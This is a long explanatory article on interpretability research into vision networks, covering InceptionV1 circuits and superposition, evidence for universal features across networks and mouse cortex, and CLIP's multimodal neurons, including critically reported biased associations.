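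The 5 × 5 grid is partly a reconstruction. In the network, a 1 × 1 convolution comes between mixed3a and the 5 × 5 filter. To get a direct connection from input channel c to output channel z, the group multiplied the two sets of weights and added over the intermediate channels b:

w[i, j, c, z] = Σ u[c, b] · v[i, j, b, z]

where u holds the 1 × 1 weights and v the 5 × 5 weights. Voss and colleagues called the result expanded weights. The formula leaves out the step between the two convolutions that turns negative totals into zero.

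Leaving out such steps can hide a connection completely. Suppose that L and R measure fine texture on the left and right of a window, and that a boundary detector adds up two neurons that each respond to a change in one direction:

boundary = max(0, L − R) + max(0, R − L)

With fine texture only on the left, L is 1, R is 0, and the boundary detector gives 1. Without the two maximum steps, the formula becomes (L − R) + (R − L), which is always zero. Voss and colleagues found this kind of cancellation in InceptionV1, where a boundary detector seemed to have almost no connection to the texture detectors two layers earlier.

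*Zoom In* describes a higher-level circuit that spans four layers and recognizes dog heads. One pathway responds to heads that face left and another to heads that face right, and each inhibits the other. Later neurons combine the two and respond to a head facing either way. Olah and his colleagues tested this interpretation by removing the detector for a head and neck facing right, and the network misclassified animals that faced right. This test is better evidence than a diagram of the circuit because the prediction could have failed.

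### A car spread over dog detectors

Channel 447 in InceptionV1's mixed4c layer is a neuron that detects cars. Its weights make it respond to windows in the upper part of its field of view and wheels in the lower part. Curve detectors feed into better curve detectors in the next layer, but the car neuron's strong connections lead to several neurons that mainly detect dogs.

Olah and colleagues called this superposition. It suggested how at least some polysemantic neurons arise. The network could separate cars from dogs, since it had a clean car neuron, but it then mixed that neuron's signal with others. The researchers believed that this mixing saves neurons and works as long as the mixed features rarely occur together.

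Two neurons are enough to show the idea. Let neuron A respond to dogs facing left, neuron B to dogs facing right, and both to cars:

| Input | A | B | max(0, A − B) | max(0, B − A) | max(0, A + B − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog facing left | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog facing right | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Car | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Both dogs at once | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last three columns are neurons in the next layer, which recover all three features from two neurons. But two dogs at the same place are indistinguishable from a car. In a large layer, the ratio of features to neurons can be much higher. A space with n dimensions can have only n directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n.

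Superposition undermines the method of reading weights. If an earlier neuron responds to five unrelated things and a later one to five others, the single weight between them stands for 5 × 5 = 25 possible connections, and nobody can adjust or interpret one of them separately. Training may have set the weight because wheels are evidence for trucks, but the same weight also connects cat faces to trucks and wheels to whatever else the later neuron detects. Other weights may have to cancel these unwanted effects.

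The group hoped either to "unfold" a trained network into one with pure features or to train networks that don't mix features. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the same early layers and found that some previously uninterpretable neurons help represent interpretable features.

### The Circuits thread and Microscope

The thread that *Zoom In* opened in Distill grew to nine articles. The second sorted the 1,056 neurons of InceptionV1's first five layers into families, some of which the group considered real and others merely convenient. *Curve Detectors* and *Curve Circuits* covered what the curve neurons respond to and how the network builds them. The remaining articles covered subjects such as equivariance and how neurons become organized in layers with several branches. By the 2020 talk, Olah estimated that the group understood about 3,000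 of the network's 10,000 neurons quite well, including about 80% of those in the early layers.

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes a feature that nobody had expected, which answers a reasonable worry that people can only recognize features they already have in mind. Fifteen neurons in mixed3a respond to fine texture on one side of their field of view and smooth areas on the other, such as a hummingbird's head feathers against a blurred background. Their weights connect them to two clusters of neurons in the previous layer, one for fine textures and one for coarse ones. All fifteen use the same two clusters and differ only in spatial arrangement. In the next layer, the detectors mainly help to find the boundaries of objects.

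OpenAI also released Microscope, a website with visualizations of every neuron in the important layers of eight or nine well-known vision networks (the announcement gives both numbers). Making such images for a whole network can take hundreds of hours of computing on graphics chips. With Microscope, anyone could look up the car neuron, or the wheel and window neurons that feed it, in seconds. Each neuron also had its own link, so researchers could check each other's claims.

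### Objections

Olah and colleagues expected critics to call their evidence too qualitative. They replied that the discovery of cells was also qualitative, yet it changed biology. This only shows that qualitative work can succeed, and the same history includes Schwann's wrong claim about how cells form. Their stronger reply is that statements about circuits are falsifiable, because anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when its weights are changed, as in the dog-head experiment.

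The choice of examples is also a concern, because the group showed circuits that it found striking, and its members described the structures they found as beautiful. Microscope and the overview of early vision reduce this problem by letting readers look up neurons that the articles don't discuss. The overview also shows the 50 neurons in the previous layer with the strongest connections to any neuron a reader selects. But at the time of the talk, the group had no good explanation for most of the neurons that the articles leave out.

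Effort is part of the reason. Cammarata and colleagues expected studying the curve family to take a week, but it took months. They replied that the basics of a neuron family are usually clear at a glance and that only a thorough study is slow. That is plausible for curves, but less so for higher layers, where polysemantic neurons are more common.

Even a well-understood neuron has many small weights that the explanation leaves out. In an online discussion of the essay, one reader worried that researchers would learn to tell good stories about 95% of the weights while missing something important in the other 5%. Another suggested rebuilding the network from the part that people understand and measuring how much worse it performs. The handwritten curve detectors are a small version of this test. For whole networks, Voss and colleagues said that they didn't know how much the small weights matter,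 but that polysemantic neurons suggest these weights could be important.

Most of the evidence also came from InceptionV1, which the group had chosen for its legible neurons. A participant in the same discussion, who had not yet read the essay, pointed to residual networks. In these, each block adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it:

x ← x + g(x)

A residual network with a very large number of blocks might reshape the data gradually, with no clear stages at which to find detectors for wheels or windows. *Zoom In* partly answers this concern by showing curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors from ResNetV2-50, a residual network. But these are early features, and they don't show that the middle and upper layers of a very deep residual network divide into readable circuits.

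### Universality since 2020

In 2020, the group called its evidence for universality anecdotal. It had found curve and high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50, and some low-level features also formed in networks trained on pictures of places. Other researchers had reported that neurons in different networks are often highly correlated, but Olah and colleagues did not consider this conclusive, because a fur detector and a detector for dogs' bodies would also be correlated. They wrote that a proper test would require identifying the same features in several layers of several networks, then showing that the same pattern of weights connects them.

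*High-Low Frequency Detectors* offers some evidence that circuits recur across networks. In each of three other networks, the weights of these detectors again split into a factor for high frequencies and one for low frequencies, arranged nearly symmetrically. In the four architectures compared for depth, the detectors appear between 29% and 33% of the way through the network. In the interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah said he found the recurrence of circuits more remarkable than that of features. The published comparison covers one simple circuit between neighbouring early layers, so it supports universality there but doesn't show whether it holds in the rest of the network.

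Evidence from other kinds of model is mixed. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) recounts that early comparisons found few one-to-one matches between neurons, but later work identified neurons with consistent meanings across separately trained copies of GPT-2.

Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, ran a much larger comparison, of 162 vision networks. They showed each network the same 22,248 photographs of objects and measured how similarly it responded to the two photographs in every pair. They did not compare single neurons, because these have no obvious counterparts in other networks. From each network's similarities they extracted 50 dimensions, and every photograph has a non-negative score on each. Animals might score high on one dimension, and red things on another.

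They then matched the dimensions of every two networks and calculated how well each matched pair agreed. A dimension's universality is its average agreement with its matches in the other 161 networks, where 0 means no more than chance. The scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Independent runs of the analysis on the same network agreed at about 0.84, so even the most universal dimensions scored well below the highest value one could expect.

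Human raters could make no sense of 78% of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4% of the most universal. This fits the hope in *Zoom In* that meaningful features are the ones that recur. But the less universal dimensions mattered just as much to a network's similarity structure, so a catalogue of shared features would leave out a large part of what each network represents. The main analysis used only the layer just before the output, and it tested features but not circuits.

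*The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (Bosch, Sommers and colleagues, 2026) disputed the idea that all capable systems converge on one best representation of the world. It argued that systems share features where they have similar constraints, such as data, senses and goals, and that their differences are often useful adaptations. A network trained to tell dog breeds apart and one trained to find tumours will detect different things, and neither has a worse model of the world. On this view, curve detectors recur because many networks learn to recognize objects in photographs.

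Mahner and colleagues' comparison of 162 networks doesn't settle this dispute. They found that differences in architecture, training objective and training data did not explain which networks had more universal dimensions, which seems to count against an account based on constraints. But all the trained networks had learned from images of the everyday world, so they shared the constraint that probably matters most.

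Brains offer a harder test of universality, since evolution and experience shaped them without the methods used to train artificial networks. Curve detectors are weak evidence because neuroscientists already believed that animals have them. Olah and colleagues thought that finding a feature in artificial networks first, and only then in brains, would be extremely strong evidence. Some neuroscientists had told them that high-low frequency detectors might be a candidate.

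Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, found something close to this. They recorded how thousands of mouse neurons responded to 5,100 photographs and trained a convolutional network to predict the responses. They then used the network to make 20 images for each neuron that should all excite it strongly but differ from one another as much as possible. This is feature visualization with a diversity term, applied to living neurons. When they showed the images to the same mice, the neurons responded on average 75% as strongly as they did to their best image, while the network had predicted 85%.

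For many neurons, the images had two parts. The neuron responded to any patch of a particular texture in one part of its field of view, while the other part required a fixed pattern. In 77% of a random sample of neurons, the texture had higher frequencies than the fixed pattern. When the researchers filled the outlines of birds and their backgrounds with stripes of different widths and angles, 99.1% of the model neurons responded most to a picture that contained a boundary. For 39.2%, that boundary was marked only by a difference in frequency.

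Ding and colleagues wrote that this organization "closely parallels" high-low frequency detectors. The match is more convincing because they were searching for any variation a neuron tolerates, not for this feature in particular. It is not exact, since the mouse neurons require a specific pattern on one side, whereas InceptionV1's detectors combine general signals for high and low frequency. The test with striped birds also took place only in the model. The two groups had a prior connection, since Sophia Sanborn, who co-wrote the study, had advised Olah's group on links to neuroscience in 2020.

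The study also included a first look at the wiring, based on a map of the connections between mouse neurons. Across 706 connected pairs, the receiving neuron tended to tolerate more variation in its preferred image than the sending neuron did. This resembles the way InceptionV1 combines simple detectors into more flexible ones. It does not show that the mouse builds its two-part neurons from separate high-frequency and low-frequency inputs, which would have to be true for the circuit to be universal.

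## Multimodal Neurons (2021): what single neurons in CLIP respond to

InceptionV1 learned to sort photographs into 1,000 fixed classes, and its neurons detect things that help with that task, such as curves, fur and car wheels. OpenAI's CLIP learned from captions instead, and people who write captions mention politicians, holidays, films and cities. Goh and colleagues applied the methods of the earlier essays to CLIP and found neurons that respond to these subjects in photographs, drawings and written words.

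### How CLIP learned

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on 400 million images from the internet, each with its accompanying text. The model consists of two networks. One turns an image into a list of numbers, and the other turns a caption into a list of the same length. Each training step takes N pairs and compares every image with every caption by the cosine of the angle between their lists:

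s[i, j] = image[i] · text[j] / (‖image[i]‖ · ‖text[j]‖)

For image i, the model's probability of choosing caption j is then

exp(s[i, j] / τ) / Σ exp(s[i, k] / τ)

where the sum runs over all N captions and τ is a constant that training also sets. Training raises the probability of the correct caption for each image, and likewise of the correct image for each caption. Radford and colleagues used N = 32,768, so each image came with one right caption and 32,767 wrong ones. If several of those images show a man at a microphone, the model can match them correctly only by recognizing the men. To use CLIP as a classifier, one writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the class whose caption is closest to the image.

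CLIP comes in several sizes. Goh and colleagues found similar neurons in all the versions they examined, but focused on the mid-sized RN50x4, whose image encoder is a convolutional residual network. They studied its last convolutional layer, which has 2,560 channels.

### Spiders, Spider-Man and the word "spider"

Michael Petrov and Goh discovered the first of these neurons while looking through dataset examples. Neuron 244 responds to photographs of Spider-Man in costume and of real spiders, to comics and spider-themed icons, and to images of the word "spider". For comparison, the essay shows a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to photographs of human faces but hardly at all to drawings of them or to text.

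All the inputs here are images, so "text" means writing that appears in a picture. Goh and colleagues left the caption side of CLIP out of their analysis because training explicitly aligns the two sides. Training did not explicitly require any single neuron on the image side to respond to both a spider and the written word "spider".

They sorted the neurons by hand into families, with examples such as these:

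| Family | Example | What excites it |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Jesus Christ | crosses, crowns of thorns, paintings of him, his written name |
| Emotion | surprise | surprised faces, even when mostly covered, and slang like "OMG!" |
| Colour | yellow | the colour, and the words "yellow", "banana" and "lemon" |
| Time | morning | morning scenes and, more weakly, breakfast |
| Typographic | "-ing" | strings of letters that resemble "ing", in various sizes and rotations |

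Other families cover religions, brands, art styles and fictional universes, and some neurons seem to respond to the number of people or objects. One neuron that responds to "Thank You" also responds to "Merci", "Danke" and the Indonesian "Selamat", although Radford's team had filtered the training text to be English. But Goh and colleagues found no case where CLIP linked a word in a non-Latin script to its meaning. Chinese writing activates the neuron for the region, whatever the words mean.

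"Multimodal Neurons" suggests that such features result naturally from connecting vision to language. Language models group words by topic, so an image network that has to match images to captions needs visual counterparts of those topics. An earlier version of CLIP, trained to predict captions word by word, seemed to have very similar features. This suggests that the captions matter more than how the network is trained on them, although the comparison was informal.

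### The Halle Berry neuron

The essay's title and framing come from neuroscience. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) recorded from eight epilepsy patients whose doctors had implanted electrodes in the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory, to find the source of their seizures. In the first session, each patient saw about 94 pictures of people, animals, objects and buildings. Later sessions used three to eight different pictures of each person or thing that had produced a response.

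One unit responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, to a drawing of her, to her in costume as Catwoman and to the letters of her name. It did not respond to pictures of Catwoman that showed someone else. Such units were rare:

- The researchers recorded 993 units, many of them small groups of neurons that the electrode could not separate.
- 132 units responded to at least one picture.
- 51 responded consistently to different pictures of the same person, animal, building or object.
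- 8 responded to a person or object and to the written name.

*Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* describes later recordings in which 314 units each responded to exactly one picture, and 86 of these also responded to the written name. That is a much larger share than 8 out of 132, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the 132 included units that responded to several pictures.

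A "grandmother neuron" is a hypothetical neuron that responds to one person and nothing else, named after a thought experiment about a cell that fires only for one's grandmother. Quian Quiroga and colleagues did not claim to have found any. Some units responded to two people, and a half-hour session can test very little of what a patient might recognize. Also, if each neuron responded to only one of the thousands of things a person knows, experimenters with fewer than a hundred pictures would seldom have one that activated a given neuron.

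Goh and colleagues likewise rejected this description for CLIP, where a Barack Obama neuron also fires, more weakly, for Michelle Obama. They compared the neurons to topics in a word embedding, and worried that even the term "concept neurons", which some neuroscientists use, would encourage people to read too much into them. Neurons in the brain also respond to associated things. The unit that responded to Jennifer Aniston fired the next day for Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*. CLIP has no Aniston neuron, but its *Friends* neuron fires for her.

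The CLIP neurons resemble the human ones, but only in what they respond to. The human evidence comes from tests with about 90 pictures, while Goh and colleagues could search millions of images for anything that activated a neuron. A CLIP neuron that responds to several unrelated things might well look perfectly selective in a 90-picture test. The comparison also doesn't show that the two kinds of neuron develop in the same way. CLIP learned from captions which things go together, whereas Quian Quiroga and colleagues suspected that the patients' neurons had acquired their responses through experience of different pictures and words for the same person.

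### A sample of 50 neurons

To estimate how common interpretable neurons are, Goh and colleagues classified a sample of 50 from the last convolutional layer. They judged 38 (76%) interpretable. Nine (18%) were polysemantic, but their facets made sense separately. They could not explain the remaining three (6%).

They gave a 95% confidence interval of 64% to 88% for the interpretable share. The usual formula for a proportion p in a sample of n reproduces it:

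p ± 1.96 · √(p · (1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.76 and n = 50, the square root is

√(0.76 × 0.24 / 50) ≈ 0.060

and 1.96 times this is about 0.12. The interval therefore runs from 0.64 to 0.88.

It accounts only for chance in which 50 neurons were sampled, and not for the possibility that another group might have judged the same neurons more strictly. For the initial survey of the layer, Goh and colleagues looked at feature visualizations, the photographs that activated each neuron most, and the English words that did so when written in an image. These all show a neuron's strongest responses, so they also studied a few neurons over their full range of activation.

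### 650 images for one neuron

Most people that CLIP models can recognize have no neuron of their own, and the models differ in which people do. Donald Trump was the only person for whom the researchers found a neuron in every model. The training data date from 2019, and a person seems more likely to have such a neuron if people discuss them often and emotionally.

To find out what this neuron responds to, they divided its range of activations into equal intervals, from the most negative to the most positive, and collected a fixed number of images for each. They had to search millions of images to fill the extreme intervals. Nick Cammarata then sorted about 650 images into categories without seeing the activations, as in the study of curve detectors. The resulting conditional probability plot shows the share of each category at each level of activation.

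More than 90% of the images that activated CLIP's Trump neuron by over 30 standard deviations were related to Donald Trump. They included photographs, caricatures, effigies and political symbols such as "Make America Great Again" hats. Images of people who had worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon, activated it less strongly. Images of rappers, the video game *Fortnite*, Martin Luther King Jr. and rainbow flags were among those that pushed its activation below zero.

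Only four images in the sample concerned black or gay rights, so the group also tested the top ten image search results for "black rights" and for "gay rights", without checking the activations first. These images reliably produced values about 3 to 6 standard deviations below zero. The negative values reveal something about the weights, but the network replaces them with zero before passing the output on. Later steps therefore receive the same value from this neuron for a rainbow flag as for any other image that leaves it silent.

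Goh and colleagues pointed out that the plot measures precision, the share of images strongly exciting the neuron that show Trump, but not recall, the share of Trump images that excite the neuron. Suppose that 100 of a million images show him, and that only ten of these excite the neuron strongly, along with one unrelated image. At high activations, 10 of 11 images, or 91%, would then show Trump. The other 90 images of him would have activations near zero, along with almost a million other images. They would make up less than 0.01% of that group and be invisible on the plot.

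To check in the other direction, the group searched for pictures of various people speaking at a microphone and measured the neuron's response to each person. This avoids the problem of rarity, but it tests the neuron only on clear photographs of faces that a search engine ranks highly.

### Region neurons and the change at medium strength

Some neurons respond to the place names, buildings, clothes, wildlife, public figures and faces of a particular region of the world. Many also respond to that region on an unlabeled world map. The regions range in size from the Northern Hemisphere, whose neuron responds to moose and coniferous forest, to the US West Coast.

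A neuron for a larger region often does not fire when a more specific one does. For example, the general United States neuron usually does not respond to the names of West Coast cities. Every model has an Australia neuron, but some have none for the United Kingdom and seem to cover it with a Europe neuron. The group suspected that a place is less likely to have its own neuron if it fits into a larger category.

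To estimate how common region neurons are, Goh and colleagues looked at the five written words that activated each neuron most strongly. All five were explicitly geographic for 64 neurons in RN50x4, or 2.5%. This count misses region neurons that respond to words like "hockey" or "volkswagen", so they grouped the neurons by how many of the five words were geographic and estimated the share of region neurons in each group. The total came to about 4% with a fairly strict definition and perhaps 8% with a loose one. The range is wide because many neurons, such as an entrepreneurship neuron that fires for California, are regional only in a secondary way.

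RN50x4 has three neurons for different parts of Africa. This surprised the researchers, who had feared that the model would treat the continent as one place. One feature visualization contained the word "Imbewu", the name of a South African television drama, which they had to look up. Still, only about 4% of the region neurons concern Africa, which has about a fifth of the world's land.

The group labelled more than 400 images for what the essay calls the East Africa neuron. The name is doubtful, since the plot's caption describes a neuron that responds most strongly to the word "Ghana", and Ghana is in West Africa. The strongest activations come from flags, country names and other national symbols. Medium activations are far more common and seem to be mostly about people's ethnicity.

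Goh and colleagues suggested that the neuron adds up evidence for a region. To use invented figures, if a country's flag appears in 1% of photographs from the region and 0.001% of others, seeing it multiplies the odds that a photograph comes from the region by 1,000. If people of African descent appear in 50% of photographs from the region and 5% of others, seeing them multiplies the odds by only 10, but they appear in 50 times as many of the region's photographs as the flag does. A neuron whose activation rises with the odds would fire strongly for the few photographs with the flag and moderately for the many with people of African descent.

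This neuron usually responds to something other than national symbols, but its top dataset examples alone would make it look like a detector of them.

### Faceted feature visualization

The standard feature visualization method from 2017 does not suit a neuron that responds to a face, a logo and a word, because the image it produces may jumble them or show only one. Goh and colleagues thought the result depends on whether these facets inhibit each other, as the two dog-head pathways in InceptionV1 do.

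Earlier remedies started from different photographs or rewarded a set of images for being diverse. Faceted feature visualization instead lets the researcher choose a theme, such as text or faces. It has three steps:

1. Collect images that fit the theme and a set of ordinary images.
2. Train a linear probe, a simple classifier that consists of one weight per channel, to tell the two sets apart from the activations of a lower layer.
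3. Optimize an image that excites the neuron through lower-layer activations that fit the theme.

If g(x) is the list of lower-layer activations for image x, f calculates the neuron's response from that list, and w holds the probe's weights, the objective is

f(g(x)) + wᵀ(g(x) ⊙ ∇f(g(x)))

where ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The part in brackets is the attribution formula from *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, applied to each lower channel. The probe's weights then reward contributions that fit the theme and penalize those that don't.

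Adding wᵀg(x) would be simpler, but Goh and colleagues got much worse images that way. An invented example with three lower channels suggests why. Assume that the theme is text and that the gradients stay constant:

| Lower channel | Gradient of the neuron | Probe weight | Gain per unit with wᵀg(x) | Gain per unit with the faceted objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter shapes | 1 | 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 1 × 1 = 2 |
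| Blank background | 0 | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 × 0 = 0 |
| Red costume | 3 | −1 | 3 − 1 = 2 | 3 − 1 × 3 = 0 |

The simple version rewards a blank background because pictures of text often have one, and it rewards the costume as much as the letters. The faceted objective rewards only the letters, because they both fit the theme and activate the neuron.

For an emotion neuron, the face theme produces recognizable expressions, such as smiling, crying or wide-eyed shock. These images show what the neuron would respond to within a theme. Because the researcher picked the theme, they are poor evidence that the neuron responds to faces in ordinary photographs. Dataset examples can show that better. The group also found feature visualization difficult on the largest CLIP models and did not know why.

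### Conjoined neurons

Many neurons in CLIP are polysemantic, as in InceptionV1, but a neuron's different meanings often seem linked. One neuron responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, and another responds to actors and velociraptors. Goh and colleagues called such neurons "conjoined" because their meanings overlap superficially in one facet, here spelling, and then extend to photographs and drawings of unrelated things.

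This differs from the InceptionV1 neuron for cats and cars, for which the group found no shared feature, and it suggests another way for polysemantic neurons to arise. Early in training, CLIP may have been unable to distinguish "Phil" in one word from "Phil" in another, so one neuron began responding to both and continued to do so. The words may also still be hard to tell apart in some situations, such as when the letters are very large. Or sharing a neuron may be efficient, as in superposition.

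The researchers hadn't ruled out coincidence. Concepts have many facets, so two chosen at random will often have something in common if one looks hard enough. One could check whether words from a polysemantic neuron share letters more often than words from randomly paired neurons, but the essay reports no such test.

### Biased associations

CLIP learned prejudices from what people post online. Goh and colleagues found a neuron that responds to images of words like "Terrorism", "Attack" and "Horror", and also to "Islam", "Allah" and "Muslim". A neuron for illegal immigration responds to Latin America. OpenAI also reported a neuron that fires for both dark-skinned people and gorillas, an association that had already led other companies' photo software to produce offensive labels.

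To check whether the link between terrorism and Islam extended beyond one neuron, the researchers compared the whole layer's responses to images of words. They first subtracted the average response to 10,000 English words. The cosine similarity between "Terrorist" and "Muslims" was then 0.52, higher than between "Terrorist" and any other word that does not contain "terror".

Without the subtraction, the cosine between "Terrorism" and "Muslim" was about 0.98, but that number means little because all the images show black letters on white. For example, two responses of (10, 1) and (10, −1), where the first entry stands for black letters on white, have a cosine of 99/101, or 0.98. Subtracting their average, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions.

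The group treated neurons for sensitive subjects as warnings about where to look for unfair behavior, not as proof of it. One "toxic" neuron responds to hate speech, but they noted that it might help CLIP match a hateful image with a caption that condemns it. Unlike testing for known biases, reading neurons can reveal a bias nobody thought to test for. Their example was a model that treats parents differently when a child's drawing hangs in the background.

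### The missing San Francisco neuron

OpenAI's researchers noticed that CLIP could often tell when their own photographs were taken in San Francisco, and sometimes in which neighbourhood. But they found no San Francisco neuron, and attribution did not break the city down neatly into parts such as "California" and "city". They believed the activations encoded the information as a direction or in some more complicated form.

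A catalogue of neurons can therefore show that CLIP represents something, but not that CLIP lacks it. The same caution applies to the three Africa neurons, since combinations of neurons may represent individual countries. Goh and colleagues also studied how neurons combine to represent emotions and how written words can mislead the model.

### Multimodal neurons in other models

CLIP learned from images and text together, but multimodal neurons can exist without joint training. In *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023), Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues studied a system that connected BEIT, a network trained on images without any text, to GPT-J, a language model trained only on text. One table of weights, trained on captions, converted BEIT's output into input for GPT-J.

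The words nearest to that input matched the images no better than random words did. The translation into words took place inside GPT-J, where some neurons responded to particular image content and raised the probability of related words. One neuron that detected horses made "horses", "racing" and "ponies" more likely.

Schwettmann and colleagues ranked neurons by activation times gradient and switched off up to 6,400 of the highest-ranked ones, about 1.4% of the total. The probability of the caption's first noun fell by 80% on average, while switching off as many random neurons in the same layers hardly changed it. This is good evidence that the group of neurons matters for captions, but little evidence about any one of them. These neurons are also "multimodal" in a different sense, in that they turn image content into words. Nobody checked whether they respond to drawings and written names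 as the Spider-Man neuron does.

In *Finding and Editing Multi-Modal Neurons in Pre-Trained Transformer* (2023), Pan, Cao and colleagues found similar neurons in LLaVA and InstructBLIP, two models that answer questions about images. They ranked neurons by how much each one's output contributed to a word in the model's caption. By changing the output weights of the top neurons, they could make a model replace a chosen word with another.

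In *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) examined versions of CLIP that process images with a vision transformer. Many neurons in these models encode the same concept, so removing one reveals little because others compensate. The researchers instead traced how each neuron influences the output through later attention steps, which combine information from different parts of the image. Each neuron had a significant effect on fewer than 2% of images, and that effect pointed in roughly one direction in the space where CLIP represents both images and captions.

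Because captions lie in the same space, Gandelsman and colleagues could describe each direction as a weighted sum of texts. The descriptions often mixed unrelated things, such as ships and cars. This seems to conflict with the 2021 finding that 76% of neurons were interpretable, but the two studies used different networks, layers and tests. The method also builds each description from a fixed number of texts, 128 in the published examples, so some variety is inevitable. But the researchers confirmed that the texts predict which images activate a neuron, so the mixtures are not just an artefact.

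Sparse autoencoders have so far found rather few multimodal features. According to *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026), the features extracted from models like CLIP tend to respond either to images or to captions. The Spider-Man neuron is consistent with this finding because it responds to a picture of a word, not to a caption given to CLIP's text encoder.

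Lanza, Lee and Wermter examined the first 5,000 features of a sparse autoencoder for LLaVA-NeXT, a successor of LLaVA, in *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* (2026). They classified 2,291 as textual, 470 as visual and 132 as multimodal. A feature counted as multimodal if a description based on its images and another based on its texts had a similarity of at least 0.8. The multimodal count depends heavily on this threshold. It would have been 223 at 0.7 and only 23 at 0.9.

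The strongest causal tests come from sound. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons*, looked for neurons that three models use for both a recording and a written description of it. For a label c, such as "angry", they scored each neuron by its average activation for c minus its average for the other labels:

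score(c) = mean(c) − average of mean(c′) over all other labels c′

They did this separately for recordings and for sentences like "The speaker feels angry", and kept the neurons near the top of both rankings. Matching recordings and descriptions shared more of these neurons than mismatched ones did. Cosine similarity between whole activation vectors barely distinguished matching pairs from mismatched ones, because most of the variation was unrelated to the label.

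Lin and colleagues then changed the shared neurons' activations by an amount they had calculated from text alone. This could make one model, Qwen2.5-Omni, answer "happy" for every silent recording, compared with 20% of them without the change and at most 45% when they changed random neurons instead. Across all three models, changing the shared neurons worked significantly better than changing random ones for 42 of 72 combinations of model and label. Only 7 of the 42 came from DeSTA2.5-Audio, which also receives a written transcript of any speech. The transcript may counteract the change, and the model's language network had never trained on sound.

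## Multimodal Neurons (2021): how concepts combine and how written words mislead the model

CLIP matches a photograph with a caption by turning the activity of many neurons into one score. Goh and colleagues examined how neurons combine in that score, first for ordinary objects and then for emotions. They also found that a handwritten word in the photograph can push the score towards the wrong answer.

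### Three neurons for each class

The simplest case is a linear classifier, which scores each ImageNet class with a weighted sum of neuron activations. Goh and colleagues trained one on CLIP's neurons with a method that sets most weights to zero. On average, each class had nonzero weights on only three of the 2,560 neurons in the layer they studied. The correct class was among the classifier's five highest scores for 56.4% of images, compared with 0.5% for random guessing.

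With three neurons per class, the classifier left the right class out of its top five for nearly half of the images. That is poor by the standards of 2021 but remarkable for so few weights. It shows that a handful of neurons carry a lot of information about an object's category, in a form that simple addition can use. It is weaker evidence about typical neurons, because training used ImageNet's labels to pick the three most useful ones for each class. It also doesn't show that CLIP itself relies on three neurons when it compares an image with a caption. Given how often the classifier missed the right class, much of what CLIP represents must lie elsewhere.

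The weights were few enough for the group to read them all. One neuron supports bald eagles, magpies, albatrosses and other birds, another supports many breeds of dog, and a third supports guitars, violins and banjos. These groups resemble WordNet, the hierarchy of concepts that ImageNet took its classes from. The match is loose, since the neuron for string instruments also supports "plectrum", and one cluster joins classes that have only water in common.

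Goh and colleagues suggested that such hierarchies may be a universal feature of learning systems, because CLIP formed them without training on ImageNet. But CLIP did train on captions, so it could have learned these groups from words like "bird" and "dog".

### From a caption to weights on neurons

CLIP normally needs no trained classifier, because each caption supplies its own weights. To see them, the group approximated the score as

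logit = x_imgᵀ · W · x_text / (‖x_img‖ · ‖x_text‖)

Here x_img lists the activations of the image neurons, x_text is the list of numbers for the caption, and W is a fixed table of numbers. For a given caption, W · x_text gives one weight per image neuron, so a researcher can see which neurons raise that caption's score.

The formula ignores where things are in the picture. CLIP's last convolutional layer has an activation vector x[i] at every position i, and an attention step condenses them into one list:

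y = W_o · Σ A[i] · W_v · x[i]

The attention weights A[i] depend on the image but always add up to 1, so if every position has the same vector x, the sum is W_v · x whatever the weights are, and the step becomes linear.

In real photographs, though, different positions can excite different neurons. Suppose one position excites only a dog neuron, (1, 0), and another only a neuron for some written word, (0, 1). Their plain average is (0.5, 0.5), but if attention gives the second position a weight of 0.9, the network works with (0.1, 0.9). Goh and colleagues called their approximation "somewhat extreme", but thought it captured the most important part of the calculation.

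One can also use the formula in reverse, choosing an image neuron and searching for the text that raises the score most. The best text for the surprise neuron began with "omg!", and the best text for a prison neuron included "street corrections inmate". The group disclosed that it cherry-picked these examples from a set of 28.

### Emotions as sums of neurons

English has many more words for emotions than CLIP has emotion neurons. To find out how CLIP represents the rest, Goh and colleagues put each word from a published list into three captions, such as "i am feeling {emotion}", and calculated the weights on the image neurons. They then trained another sparse classifier to find the few neurons that best distinguish one emotion word's weights from the others'. These are some of the results:

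| Emotion | Neurons |
|---|---|
| Bored | relaxed + grumpy |
| Jealous | success + grumpy |
| Surprised | celebration + shock |
| Inquisitive | question mark + shocked |
| Intimate | soft smile + heart − sick |

Some sums include neurons for objects or periods, such as lightning in "powerful" and the years 2000 to 2012 in "embarrassed". Others contain prejudices. "Confident" includes a neuron for overweight people, and "pressured" includes one for Asian culture.

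The published equations leave out part of how CLIP handles these words, because the group manually removed neurons that respond to bigrams (pairs of letters or words). The method also finds only differences between emotions, so a neuron that supported all of them equally would not appear in any equation, however important it was.

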